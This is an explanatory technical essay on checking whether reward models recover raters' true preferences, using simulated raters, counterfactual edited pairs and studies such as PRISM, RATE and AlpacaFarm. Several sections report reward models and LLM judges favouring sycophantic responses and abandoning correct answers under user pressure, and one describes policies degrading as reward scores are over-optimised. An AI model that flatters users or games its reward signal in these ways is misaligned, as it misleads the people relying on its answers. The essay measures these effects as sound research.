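A reward model can predict held-out choices well and still be wrong about why raters made them, for example by responding to length when the raters cared about accuracy. An analyst can't check this directly against real raters' true preferences, because those are unknown. But the analyst can simulate raters with known preferences, have them judge the real responses, and test whether a model fitted to their choices recovers those preferences.

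Cognitive scientists call this *parameter recovery*. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call it a crucial part of any analysis that uses a model. Their recipe is to simulate data with known values, fit the model to those data and compare the fitted values with the true ones. For a reward model, it could go like this:

1. Take the prompts and response pairs that real raters judged. If length and accuracy rise together in those pairs, they should do so in the test too.
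2. Invent the raters. Each one needs a scoring rule, such as 2 points for a correct answer and 0.4 for every extra 50 words, and a level of noise.
3. Have each invented rater make as many choices as a real one did.
4. Fit the reward model to these choices with the usual code and settings.
5. Plot the recovered values against the true ones. Look for a weak correlation, for values that come back too high or too low, and for errors that go together. If the length weight comes back too high whenever the accuracy weight comes back too low, the pairs can't separate the two.
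6. Repeat the whole thing many times, with more noise and with fewer choices.

Wilson and Collins advise analysts to simulate values in the range they find in real data, because a fit can recover values in one range but not in another. For example, score differences of 6 and 8 correspond to preference probabilities of 0.998 and 0.9997, which no dataset of ordinary size could distinguish. If recovery fails, there may be too little data for the model, or the code may contain a bug, which Wilson and Collins say is "fairly likely" in their experience.

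The number of choices per rater matters a great deal. Suppose an analyst invents 1,000 raters and shows them pairs in which one response is longer by a fixed amount and the two are otherwise equal. Rater $j$ chooses the longer one with probability $\sigma(w_j)$, and the weights $w_j$ average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After $n$ choices, the estimate of one rater's weight has an error variance of about $1/(0.24n)$, where 0.24 is $p(1-p)$ for a preference probability of 0.60. The correlation between true and recovered weights is then roughly

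$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 1/(0.24n)}}.$$

| Choices per rater | Correlation between true and recovered weights |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.81 |
| 2,000 | 0.97 |

Even with 20 choices per rater, the average weight across the 1,000 raters is estimated with a standard error of only about 0.016. A dataset can therefore be very informative about the population but nearly useless for describing one person.

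Recovery can also fail when the model leaves out something that affects choices. Wilson and Collins simulated players who chose between two slot machines and tended to favour the left one. When the fitted model had no term for this tendency, it recovered the players' speed of learning and noise poorly, and adding the term fixed most of the problem. A rater's tendency to favour one side of the screen could similarly distort the recovered scores. Suppose a rater's true score difference between two responses is 1, and being on the right adds 1 to a response's log-odds of being chosen. If the order is random and the model ignores it, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring response averages $(\sigma(2)+\sigma(0))/2 = 0.69$, and the model recovers a difference of 0.80 instead of 1.

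Recovering known preferences shows only that a procedure works in the best case, because simulated raters follow the model exactly and real raters don't. Even predicting real choices perfectly could leave open what people value. The test is therefore most useful for ruling out procedures. If a procedure can't find preferences that the analyst put in the data, nobody should trust what it finds in real data.

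### What choices can reveal about scores

Even unlimited choices cannot fully determine the true scores. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge every possible pair without limit, the fitted scores equal the true ones up to a constant. In practice, each prompt has its own unknown constant, so a recovery test should compare score differences within prompts. Correlating raw scores across prompts could make a perfect model appear to fail.

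Choices also can't separate the scale of the preferences from the noise. If $u$ is the rater's true score for a response and $T$ is the rater's level of noise, the preference probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{T}\right),$$

and doubling both the scores and $T$ changes nothing. A rater with a small length weight may care little about length or may just be erratic about everything. The ratio of two weights doesn't have this problem, because $T$ cancels, so an analyst can say that a rater weighs correctness five times as heavily as a given amount of length.

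Slips are a partial exception. A rater who clicks the wrong button in 10% of comparisons never chooses the better response with probability above 0.90, so the slip rate can be estimated from pairs in which one response is far better. But when two responses are nearly equal, this rater's choice probability, $0.1 + 0.8\,\sigma(d)$, is almost the same as $\sigma(0.8d)$, the probability for a rater who never slips but has slightly weaker preferences. The two kinds of rater therefore can't be distinguished using only close pairs.

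Some noise in raters' choices helps in recovering their preferences. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) imagine a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is a bad bet if the win is worth 9 and a good one if it is worth 11. In both cases, a rater who sees only outcomes and never errs will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so these choices give only the order of the outcomes. If raters sometimes choose the worse outcome, how often they do so also shows how far apart the outcomes are in value.

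### Two coffee drinkers in one model

Dumoulin and colleagues give a simple case in which every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model and the recovery still fails. Two people compare coffees served at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, and the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. Suppose their scores are as follows:

| | Hot | Lukewarm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
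| First rater | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Second rater | −4 | 1 | 2 |

If each makes half of the choices, the probability that lukewarm beats hot is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(1-2) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(1+4) = \tfrac12(0.269 + 0.993) = 0.63.$$

By symmetry, lukewarm also beats cold with probability 0.63, and hot and cold tie at 0.50. A pooled model fits these three probabilities exactly by scoring hot and cold at 0 and lukewarm at 0.54. It therefore ranks lukewarm first, though neither rater does. Pooling averages the raters' probabilities, not their scores, so the model also fails to recover their average scores, which put lukewarm 2 points above hot and cold instead of 0.54.

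Held-out tests on pairs would not reveal the problem, because the model's probabilities for all three pairs are correct. Choices among all three drinks at once would reveal it. If both people chose with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, they would pick lukewarm 27% of the time, whereas the pooled scores imply 46%. Rater identifiers would also reveal it, because a rater who chooses hot over lukewarm will also choose hot over cold 99% of the time, whereas the pooled model predicts 50%.

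How bad this is depends on whether the café can serve people different drinks. If everyone has to get the same one, lukewarm is a good compromise, worth 1 point to each person, while hot or cold would average −1. The pooled model is then a good scoring function, but it still misrepresents the raters. If the café could have asked both people what they like, each gets one point less when it relies on the pooled model instead.

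Dumoulin and colleagues ran the coffee experiment as a simulation, then repeated it with text. They trained two small language models, one on short sentences and one on long ones, and used each as a simulated rater that prefers sentences of the length it was trained on. Then they adapted a third model to 32,768 choices drawn at random from the two raters. It wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either of the first two models. When the choices came from a single simulated rater that liked short and long sentences but not medium ones, the adapted model correctly wrote short and long ones. The earlier error therefore came from pooling two raters, not from having two preferred lengths.

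In the coffee simulation, the method separated the two raters without identifiers, but it had to be given the number of rater types. The same approach failed on the sentences. Recording who made each choice is much easier than inferring it.

The sentence experiment also shows how easily a simulated rater can end up with different preferences from those the analyst intended. At first, the rater built from long sentences chose a short sentence over a long one 97% of the time. It was comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which are lower for long sentences because they contain more words. Dividing each sentence's log-probability by its length reduced the figure to 5%. Without checking the rater's choices, an analyst might have blamed the reward model for failing to recover a preference for long sentences that was never present in those choices.

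### Telling theories of judgment apart

In parameter recovery, the analyst assumes that the model has the right form. *Model recovery* tests whether the analyst could tell which of several theories produced the choices. The analyst simulates raters who follow each theory, fits every theory to every set of choices, and counts how often each theory fits best. The counts form a *confusion matrix*, with a row for each true theory and a column for each best-fitting theory. If recovery were perfect, all the counts would fall on the diagonal.

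Take two theories about the raters from the earlier example, who prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ with probability 0.90 each. In the first theory, they never slip. In the second, they slip in 10% of comparisons, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three pairs. The theory with slips has an extra parameter and always fits at least as well, so a fair comparison needs a penalty. Wilson and Collins use the Bayesian information criterion, which charges each parameter the logarithm of the number of observations. With 50 choices on each of the three pairs, an approximate calculation gives this matrix:

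| True theory | "No slips" fits best | "Slips" fits best |
|---|---|---|
| No slips | 99% | 1% |
| Slips in 10% of comparisons | 80% | 20% |

An analyst with this dataset would usually miss the slips. With 200 choices per pair, the analyst would find them a little over half the time, and with 1,000, almost always.

With real raters, the analyst knows which theory won and wants to infer which is true, so they need to read the columns. If both theories were equally plausible to start with, a win for "slips" makes it about 95% likely that raters slip, since $20/(20+1) = 0.95$. A win for "no slips" makes that theory only 55% likely, up from 50%. Wilson and Collins found the same asymmetry among five theories of how people play slot machines. The most complex theory won only 30% of the time when it was true, but when it did win, it was 97% likely to be true. The simplest theory always won when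 it was true, but a win made it only 54% likely to be true.

The best-fitting model has only been shown to fit better than the other models tested. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating choices from it and checking whether they look like the real ones. They describe a case in which a model that tends to repeat earlier choices fitted the data better than a model that responds to rewards. When researchers simulated choices from the repeating model, it couldn't switch after the better option changed, although the player it was supposed to describe did. A pooled model of the coffee drinkers would fail a similar check if someone looked at one person's choices together.

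The wrong theory can also mislead an analyst about what raters value. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study how people combine ratings of separate criteria, such as a hotel's rooms and location, into an overall score. Most analysts assume a weighted sum, but an evaluator might let the weakest criterion decide, so that a wonderful location can't make up for a filthy room. Kitch and Shah prove that when evaluators combine criteria in more complex ways, an analyst who fits a weighted sum to an unbalanced sample can conclude that the less important of two criteria matters more.

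They also simulated evaluators with known preferences, whose overall scores were a weighted sum of the ratings on each criterion, the rating on the weakest criterion, or a product of the ratings raised to powers. Their more flexible method, which assumes only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score, did about as well as linear regression on the weighted sum and much better on the other two. On real hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, it reduced the error not caused by noise in the ratings by up to 69%. But the noise was so large that predictions improved only modestly, so an analyst who looked only at predictive accuracy might see little reason to give up the weighted sum.

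### Summed reward or regret

Knox and colleagues compared two theories of how people choose between clips of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox and colleagues suspected that people respond more to how good the decisions were. They measured this by *regret*, which is how much a clip falls short of the best that anyone could have done from its starting point. When actions have predictable results,

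$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}}),$$

where $R$ is the sum of rewards in the clip and $V$ is the most reward still obtainable from a position. The clip with less regret is more likely to win, with log-odds equal to the difference.

Suppose a delivery van is ten moves from its destination, each ordinary move costs 1, and arriving earns 50. The best possible total is $50 - 9 = 41$. In one clip the van makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward theory predicts an even split. The best possible total from the van's final position is 43 in the first clip and 39 in the second. The first clip therefore has a regret of $41 - (-2 + 43) = 0$ and the second $41 - (-2 + 39) = 4$, so the regret theory predicts that the first will be preferred with probability $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$.

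The researchers began with simulated raters on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks. They used each theory to generate a set of choices, then fitted a reward function to those choices with the same theory. A planner found the best behaviour under the fitted rewards, and the researchers scored that behaviour by the true rewards. Regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the other theory at every sample size, with and without noise. This tested parameter recovery for each theory separately, but it doesn't give a confusion matrix because the researchers didn't fit either theory to the other's choices here.

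Part of the reason is the unknown constant. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change the summed-reward theory's predictions for clips of equal length. But if it changes the reward per move from -1 to +1, the van does best by driving around forever. This problem doesn't arise for an assistant that gets one score for a finished response, because the constant is the same whatever it writes.

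For the human test, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards as sums of money, let them drive the van and then asked them to choose between clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or been too inattentive, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Because the researchers had taught the rewards themselves, they knew, at least approximately, what the participants were trying to achieve. The experiment is therefore much closer to a recovery test than one using ordinary preference data can be.

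| Theory | Log loss on held-out choices | Average probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The averages are geometric means. Regret predicts better, but both theories leave most of the variation unexplained. When the researchers learned the rewards from the choices, as if they did not already know them, both theories led to near-optimal behaviour with about 180 choices or more. With about 18 to 90 choices, regret succeeded more often. The comparison, if anything, favoured summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices specifically to help it. Without that batch, summed reward did worse than driving at random.

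In their follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose instead of changing the theory. They taught ten people to calculate summed reward and choose by it, taught another ten to do the same with regret, and gave a third ten no such training. Each trained group's choices fitted the theory it had learned significantly better than the untrained group's choices did.

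The choices of people trained on regret yielded better reward functions than the untrained group's choices, but the choices of people trained on summed reward yielded comparatively poor ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to the summed-reward theory's failure to determine the rewards. These raters followed the assumed theory unusually closely, but the analyst still couldn't recover the rewards they had in mind. A model can therefore fit raters' choices better without recovering their rewards better.

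Next, they trained people on the van game and tested them on a different one with a spaceship. Only the training in summed reward carried over, perhaps because calculating regret tired people out. But untrained people's choices already fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted summed reward, so training in regret had less room to improve the fit. In another experiment, they changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect, though with nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

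A theory of how raters judge therefore holds only for raters with particular instructions. A company that rewords the question on its rating screen may have to run the tests again. The choice between the two theories matters less for chat assistants, because most training treats a whole response as a single step, and in that case the theories make the same predictions. Their predictions could differ when raters judge long conversations or an agent's sequence of actions.

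### Individual weights in the PRISM ratings

Chen and colleagues used simulated recovery to interpret real ratings of AI responses, from the 1,396 PRISM participants. They treat each rating as a sum of several parts:

$$\text{rating} = a + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{12} x_{12} + m + p + \text{noise}.$$

The term $a$ is fixed for each conversation and absorbs everything its responses share, so the model compares only responses to the same prompt. The $x$ values are twelve features that a program can compute from the text, such as length, lists and refusal phrases, and each $\beta$ is the weight on one feature. The other terms account for which of the 21 AI models wrote the response, its listed position and noise.

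Length had the largest weight. Each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more points on the 100-point scale (standard error 0.31). Relevance to the prompt came next at 3.69, and refusal language had a weight of −2.14. These are associations in ordinary responses, so they don't show that padding a response would raise its rating.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether people differ in these weights. They adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings and let each weight vary between people and between conversations. On the adjusted scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. The weights on four other features also varied reliably between people: refusal language, coherence, informational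 density, and lists and headings.

Simulations supported this result. The test statistic for individual differences in length weights was 103, and it never exceeded 5.7 in 100 simulated datasets without such differences. When Chen and colleagues simulated 50 datasets with a standard deviation of 0.171, the procedure detected the differences in all 50 and estimated the standard deviation as 0.172 on average. The procedure can therefore recover how much length weights vary across the population, if people's weights and errors roughly follow the distributions that the model assumes.

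Participants' comments also support this. After a conversation, some wrote that the answers should have been shorter or longer. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Oddly, requests had no clear connection with the weight participants gave length in the same conversation.

But Chen and colleagues could not reliably recover one person's weights. They split each participant's conversations at random into two halves and estimated the weights separately in each. If the estimates captured something lasting about the person, they should agree between the two halves. Across the twelve features, the correlation between halves averaged 0.021.

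Chen and colleagues tested whether correlations this low could occur even if people do differ. They simulated participants with stable differences of the size they had estimated, each rating as many responses as the real person did. The simulated correlations between halves were just as low, averaging 0.020. Participants had a median of six conversations, with up to four first responses in each, so each half contained very little information. Even when they doubled the spread between people, no feature's correlation went above 0.133.

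| Simulated spread between people | Correlation between halves, length weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| As estimated | 0.044 |
| Twice as large | 0.133 |
| Observed in the real ratings | 0.018 |

For length, the real correlation falls between the first two rows. With about 1,400 people, the correlation from a single split has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so one split isn't enough to distinguish those rows. A rougher estimate of the spread uses the same split halves but makes fewer assumptions. It gives a variance of 5.9 squared rating points, with an interval from −10.2 to 19.9. The main model's estimate of 0.17 is equivalent to a variance of about 19, near the top of that interval. People probably differ in how much they like length, but perhaps by less than the main model's estimate.

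Estimating a personal weight would take about 65 conversations per person before half the variance in the estimates reflected real differences. This figure comes from applying the Spearman-Brown formula for longer tests to a correlation of 0.044 between two halves of about three conversations each. A study that chose pairs to differ mainly in length could need far fewer.

### What the personal weights were worth

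The individual estimates hardly helped with prediction, as the low correlations would suggest. Chen and colleagues predicted which of two responses the participant rated higher in held-out conversations. A pooled model was right 65.8% of the time. They then tried adding various kinds of information about the person, or replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
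|---|---|---|
| The person's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Which AI models the person liked before | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Written requests from other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A more flexible pooled model | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The best personal information added 0.13 points, and improving the pooled model added more than eight times as much, so a developer with six conversations per user should work on the pooled model first. Personal weights did slightly improve predictions of the ratings themselves, much as Raj's adjustment improved predicted ratings without changing the winners.

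Users may want different things even if these results can't recover each person's preferences, because the simulation shows that even real differences would have left almost no trace in the split halves. A further simulation could give the predictor each invented person's true weights and measure how much accuracy improves. A large gain would justify collecting more ratings per person, while a tiny gain would mean that more ratings wouldn't help much, however reliably people differ.

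With real raters, the closest substitute for known preferences is the preferences they report, and Chen and colleagues show that these are hard to use. Participants had said how much they cared about factuality, creativity and five other qualities. On average, people who cared more about a quality gave no more weight to the text measure meant to capture it (for factuality, a count of numbers and capitalised words). But they did give higher ratings to AI models that other participants had found strong on that quality. An analyst who had used only the text measures might have concluded that people don't know what they want, but the mismatch was at least partly due to flaws in the measures.

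### Recovery with a neural reward model

Chen and colleagues fitted a model with twelve named features, but a neural reward model has no single parameter for length. Two networks with very different parameters can also give the same scores, so comparing true and recovered parameters one by one would not show whether the preferences had been recovered. Instead, the analyst has to check whether the score differences on new pairs match those of the invented raters, and whether the score changes by the right amount when only the length changes.

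Dumoulin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They simulated a rater whose preferences over a single number had two peaks, generated 32,768 choices and trained a small network on them. The network's scores reproduced both peaks. Text is much harder, because 32,768 choices cover a tiny fraction of possible sentences, and a reward model depends heavily on what the underlying language model learned before it saw any choices. That earlier training could help the reward model recover a preference for correct answers from few examples. It could also lead the model to reward a familiar feature, such as a confident tone, that happened to accompany correctness in the rated pairs.

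The figures from PRISM don't carry over to such a network. A network that learns what kinds of rater exist might estimate a new person's preferences from fewer choices than a separate regression needs, as Higashi's model did with 10–20 judgments of faces or artworks. But a bigger network can't extract information that a person's few choices don't contain, and a pooled one will still average opposing preferences into something that suits neither group. Before collecting personal ratings, a developer could give simulated raters a known spread of length preferences, train the actual reward model on their choices, and measure how many choices per rater the model needs to recover that spread.

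## Comparing the model's biases with the raters' biases

The analyst can set how much length affects simulated raters' choices, but has to measure the effect for real raters by lengthening some responses, changing nothing else, and counting how many people prefer the longer versions. A model of the raters should favour those versions to the same degree. If raters choose them 60% of the time, an average prediction of 0.50 is as wrong as one of 0.70.

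Developers usually treat a preference for long or flattering responses as a defect to remove. This test only compares the model with the raters, so it doesn't need an outside standard for what counts as a bias.

### Running the test

The analyst starts with *counterfactual pairs*, each made of two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in one feature only. Several raters then judge each pair in random order. They should come from the population that the model is meant to describe. For pair $i$, let $h_i$ be the share of raters who choose the version with more of the feature, and let $d_i$ be that version's score minus the other's. The gap between model and raters is

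$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\sigma(d_i) - h_i\big].$$

A positive gap means that the model favors the feature more than the raters do. If the differences in brackets have a standard deviation of 0.30, then 100 pairs give a 95% interval of about 6 percentage points either way, and 400 pairs give about 3. An interval that includes zero doesn't establish a match, because a small study has a wide interval whatever the true gap is. It's better to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, say 5 points, and require the whole interval to lie between −5 and 5. The average gap can also be close to zero because the model overrates long responses to some prompts and underrates them for others, so the individual pairs should be checked too.

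The hardest part is changing one feature of a response without changing anything else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called RATE, in which a language model (here GPT-4o) rewrites a response to add the feature and then rewrites the result to remove it. The paper compares the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's style would appear in both.

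This doesn't stop the rewriter from changing more than it should. One instruction asked GPT-4o to make a response longer and change nothing else, which is impossible because the extra words add meaning. In their example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise turned into one that recommended at least 30 minutes a day and mentioned "muscular fortification" and cortisol, so the two versions differed in information and jargon as well as length. An analyst can catch some of this by measuring other features in both versions and asking separate raters whether the facts changed. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, made their edits with fixed rules, discarded versions that differed too much from the original, and required edited maths and code to keep elements such as numbers. Even so, they accept that some edits may have removed useful information.

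### Five features and four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. The prompts for the first three came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous AI systems. For sycophancy the researchers generated prompts that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about language-processing research. Three online participants in the United States and Britain judged each pair, except for the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged themselves. The vagueness results therefore compare the models with experts who knew what the study was looking for.

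The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all had learned from Skywork, a public mixture of preference datasets. With $H_i = 1$ if the majority of the three people preferred the edited response and 0 otherwise, the two measures were

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[d_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[d_i > 0] - H_i\,\big|.$$

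The model's skew is how often it scores the edited response higher, and the raters' skew is the average of $H_i$. Miscalibration is how often the model and the majority of raters pick different responses. Despite its name, it doesn't involve predicted probabilities.

The reward models scored the longer response higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. I estimate from the number of pairs without ties (89 and 91) that the 95% intervals for these gaps run from about 12 to 41 points for length and 13 to 40 for jargon. The models therefore seem more biased than these people towards length and jargon, but by an uncertain amount. For structure, the models favoured the edited response in 89.5% of pairs, and people favoured it about as often. The models favoured the more sycophantic response slightly less often than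 people, who split roughly evenly.

Miscalibration was about 15% for structure, 41% for sycophancy, and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. The figure for structure is only about four points below the 19% disagreement expected from two judges who each pick the list 89.5% of the time regardless of quality. For jargon, independent choices at the observed rates would produce disagreement on 49% of pairs, so the reward models had essentially no ability to predict which jargon-filled responses people would accept.

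The human votes were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a split one. On that scale, three people flipping coins would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes declared a tie. The raters averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so when a model disagrees with their majority, that majority may have arisen by chance.

The participants hadn't supplied the Skywork labels. In a sample of the Skywork data where only one of two responses contained jargon, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time. The models' 47.5% is closer to that than to the participants' 20.9%. Perhaps the models reflect the preferences of the people behind the Skywork labels fairly well, and the new participants dislike jargon more. Or perhaps jargon in ordinary responses comes with expertise, and the models learned to reward it even where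 GPT-4o had merely added it. Having the original raters judge the edited pairs would separate these explanations.

### What a majority vote hides

Both measures reduce each judgment to a winner, and this can make a perfect model of the raters look bad. Suppose 60% of raters would choose the longer response in every pair. A model that always outputs 0.60 is exactly right, but it scores the longer response higher every time, so its skew is 100%. The majority of three raters picks the longer response in

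$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

of pairs. The perfect model therefore appears to lean 35 points too far and to have a miscalibration of 35%. A wildly overconfident model that always outputs 0.95 gets the same two results. Comparing average probabilities with the share of individual votes tells them apart at once, since the gap $g$ is zero for the first and 35 points for the second.

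Majority votes exaggerate the human leaning too. If all the length pairs were alike, a majority preference of 33.7% would correspond to about 39% of individual votes. Exaggeration probably doesn't explain the whole published gap for length, because the models and the people fall on opposite sides of 50%. But recalculating the gap from the models' scores and individual votes could change its size a good deal.

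### Removing a leaning is not the same as matching it

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to fix the models with extra training data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. In the new pair, the preferred response is unchanged and the rejected one has, for example, more jargon. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

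| Feature | Change in skew, points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

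With the extra training data, the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The clear gains are on jargon and vagueness. The models had favored structure and sycophancy no more than people did, and after the extra training they favored them less. This is expected because the response with the feature always loses in the new pairs, however much raters like the feature. To match the raters, the training data would need their real choices on edited pairs, including those where they prefer the edited version.

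Much of the work on reward-model bias has this one-sided aim. DynaCF gives less weight in training to any pair on which a surface edit changes the current model's scores a lot, regardless of how much the edit would change people's judgments. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer response. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test of 1,000 pairs in which the person rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A model that favoured length exactly as much as people do would do badly on this test, because it includes only pairs where people chose the shorter response.

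Other studies report a reward model's bias without a comparable figure for human raters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models abandon a correct answer after the user suggests a wrong one, and found rates from 11.7% to 86.9%, depending on the model and the questions. These rates are bad for a scoring function, but whether they are wrong for a model of the raters depends on how often raters would do the same.

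### Matching the raters' variability as well

An early attempt to deliberately copy the raters' leanings used *LLM judges*, which are general-purpose language models prompted to choose the better of two responses. They do much the same job as reward models but aren't fitted to particular raters' choices. Their leanings come from their earlier training and the wording of the prompt, so they can differ from a reward model's. The three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or 2025, chose the sycophantic response roughly 75–85% of the time. Developers also train reward models on judges' verdicts, which can pass on the judges' leanings.

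In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated raters cheap enough to use for testing training methods. They wrote 13 prompts for three OpenAI models, including one that asked for a preference for long responses and one that asked for a preference for short ones. On ordinary pairs of responses, people preferred the longer one 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%. When only one response had lists, people preferred it 69% of the time and the simulated raters 63%.

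These matches are close, but they were measured on natural responses, where longer answers often contain more information. That may be why people favoured length here and in the PRISM ratings, but not in the pairs that GPT-4o had padded. A simulated rater could match the 62% and still react quite differently to padding. Dubois and colleagues also selected their raters, keeping only the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time.

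Dubois and colleagues also wanted the simulated raters to disagree as much as people do. They measured how often one judgment differed from the majority of three others:

| Source of judgments | Disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| People | 0.35 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated raters | 0.26 |
| 13 simulated raters, with 25% of choices flipped | 0.43 |

The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the whole pool did, so a test of accuracy would have picked it. But when policies learned from human choices, raising the reward model's score improved the responses up to a point and then made them worse. Training on the flipped choices reproduced this decline, while training on the single prompt's choices didn't. The match with human choices is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% flip rate because it was the lowest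 they tried that produced the decline.

Randomly flipping some of the model's choices to match the raters' variability also weakens the model's biases, which can stop them matching the raters' biases. The flipping moves every rate halfway towards 50%, so a 64% preference for longer responses becomes 57%. An analyst who adds this noise has to check the biases again afterwards.

Training on the more realistic simulation produced a worse policy. When people compared responses from the policy trained on the flipped choices with those from a reference model, they preferred the policy's 43% of the time, about the same as before training (44%). The figure was 50% for a policy trained on choices from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% for one trained on human choices.

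### Better predictions with worse weights

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM judges weigh features by splitting each judgment into two parts. *Perception* is which response the judge finds clearer, more detailed, more correct and so on. *Prioritisation* is how much each of these attributes counts towards the overall choice. They asked 21 LLM judges about 87 attributes on 50,013 response pairs, then fitted a logistic regression from each judge's attribute judgments to its overall choices, which is policy capturing applied to language models instead of clinicians.

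When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 overall, though all of them found the second plan more specific. The fitted weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61, but were very stable within each judge. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how judges prioritize the attributes. Seven people showed the same pattern in a small study of 21 disputed cases, agreeing 57.6% of the time overall and 92.8% of the time on attributes.

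The 85.9% agreement figure excludes two judges with severe position bias. It also counts only comparisons on which each judge in a pair gave the same answer in both presentation orders, which removes many of the close calls. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2%) and the correctness of the final answer (66.0%). Different priorities alone don't explain disagreement about whether an answer is right.

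Cao and colleagues then tried to make four judges agree better with the labels in the original datasets, which came from people, AI systems and benchmarks. For each dataset, they calculated target weights that best predicted the labels from the judge's attribute judgments. One method was to put the six most important attributes into the prompt as criteria. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, this raised accuracy in predicting the labels from 63.8% to 66.8%. But the judge's fitted weights moved further from the target weights, with similarity falling from 58.9 to 54.2 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

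On the other three judges, accuracy and similarity rose together. The fall in similarity was also modest, and with 87 overlapping attributes, a regression can shift weight between near-synonyms without changing behaviour much. Still, this one case shows that a gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee better weights. Edited pairs would test the weights more directly than another regression.

### Leanings that the raters didn't supply

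Counterfactual pairs test only the features that someone thought of. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) searched more widely. It had ten reward models score every token (word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model put "love" near the top, and another from the same developer put "freedom" first. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and some models gave very low scores to words for minority groups.

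Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. Rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) averaged 0.29 between the models and the visitors, and 0.55 between pairs of models. Out of more than 7,000 items, the visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th and the models ranked it around 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear disproportionately in the rejected, unsafe responses of the training data.

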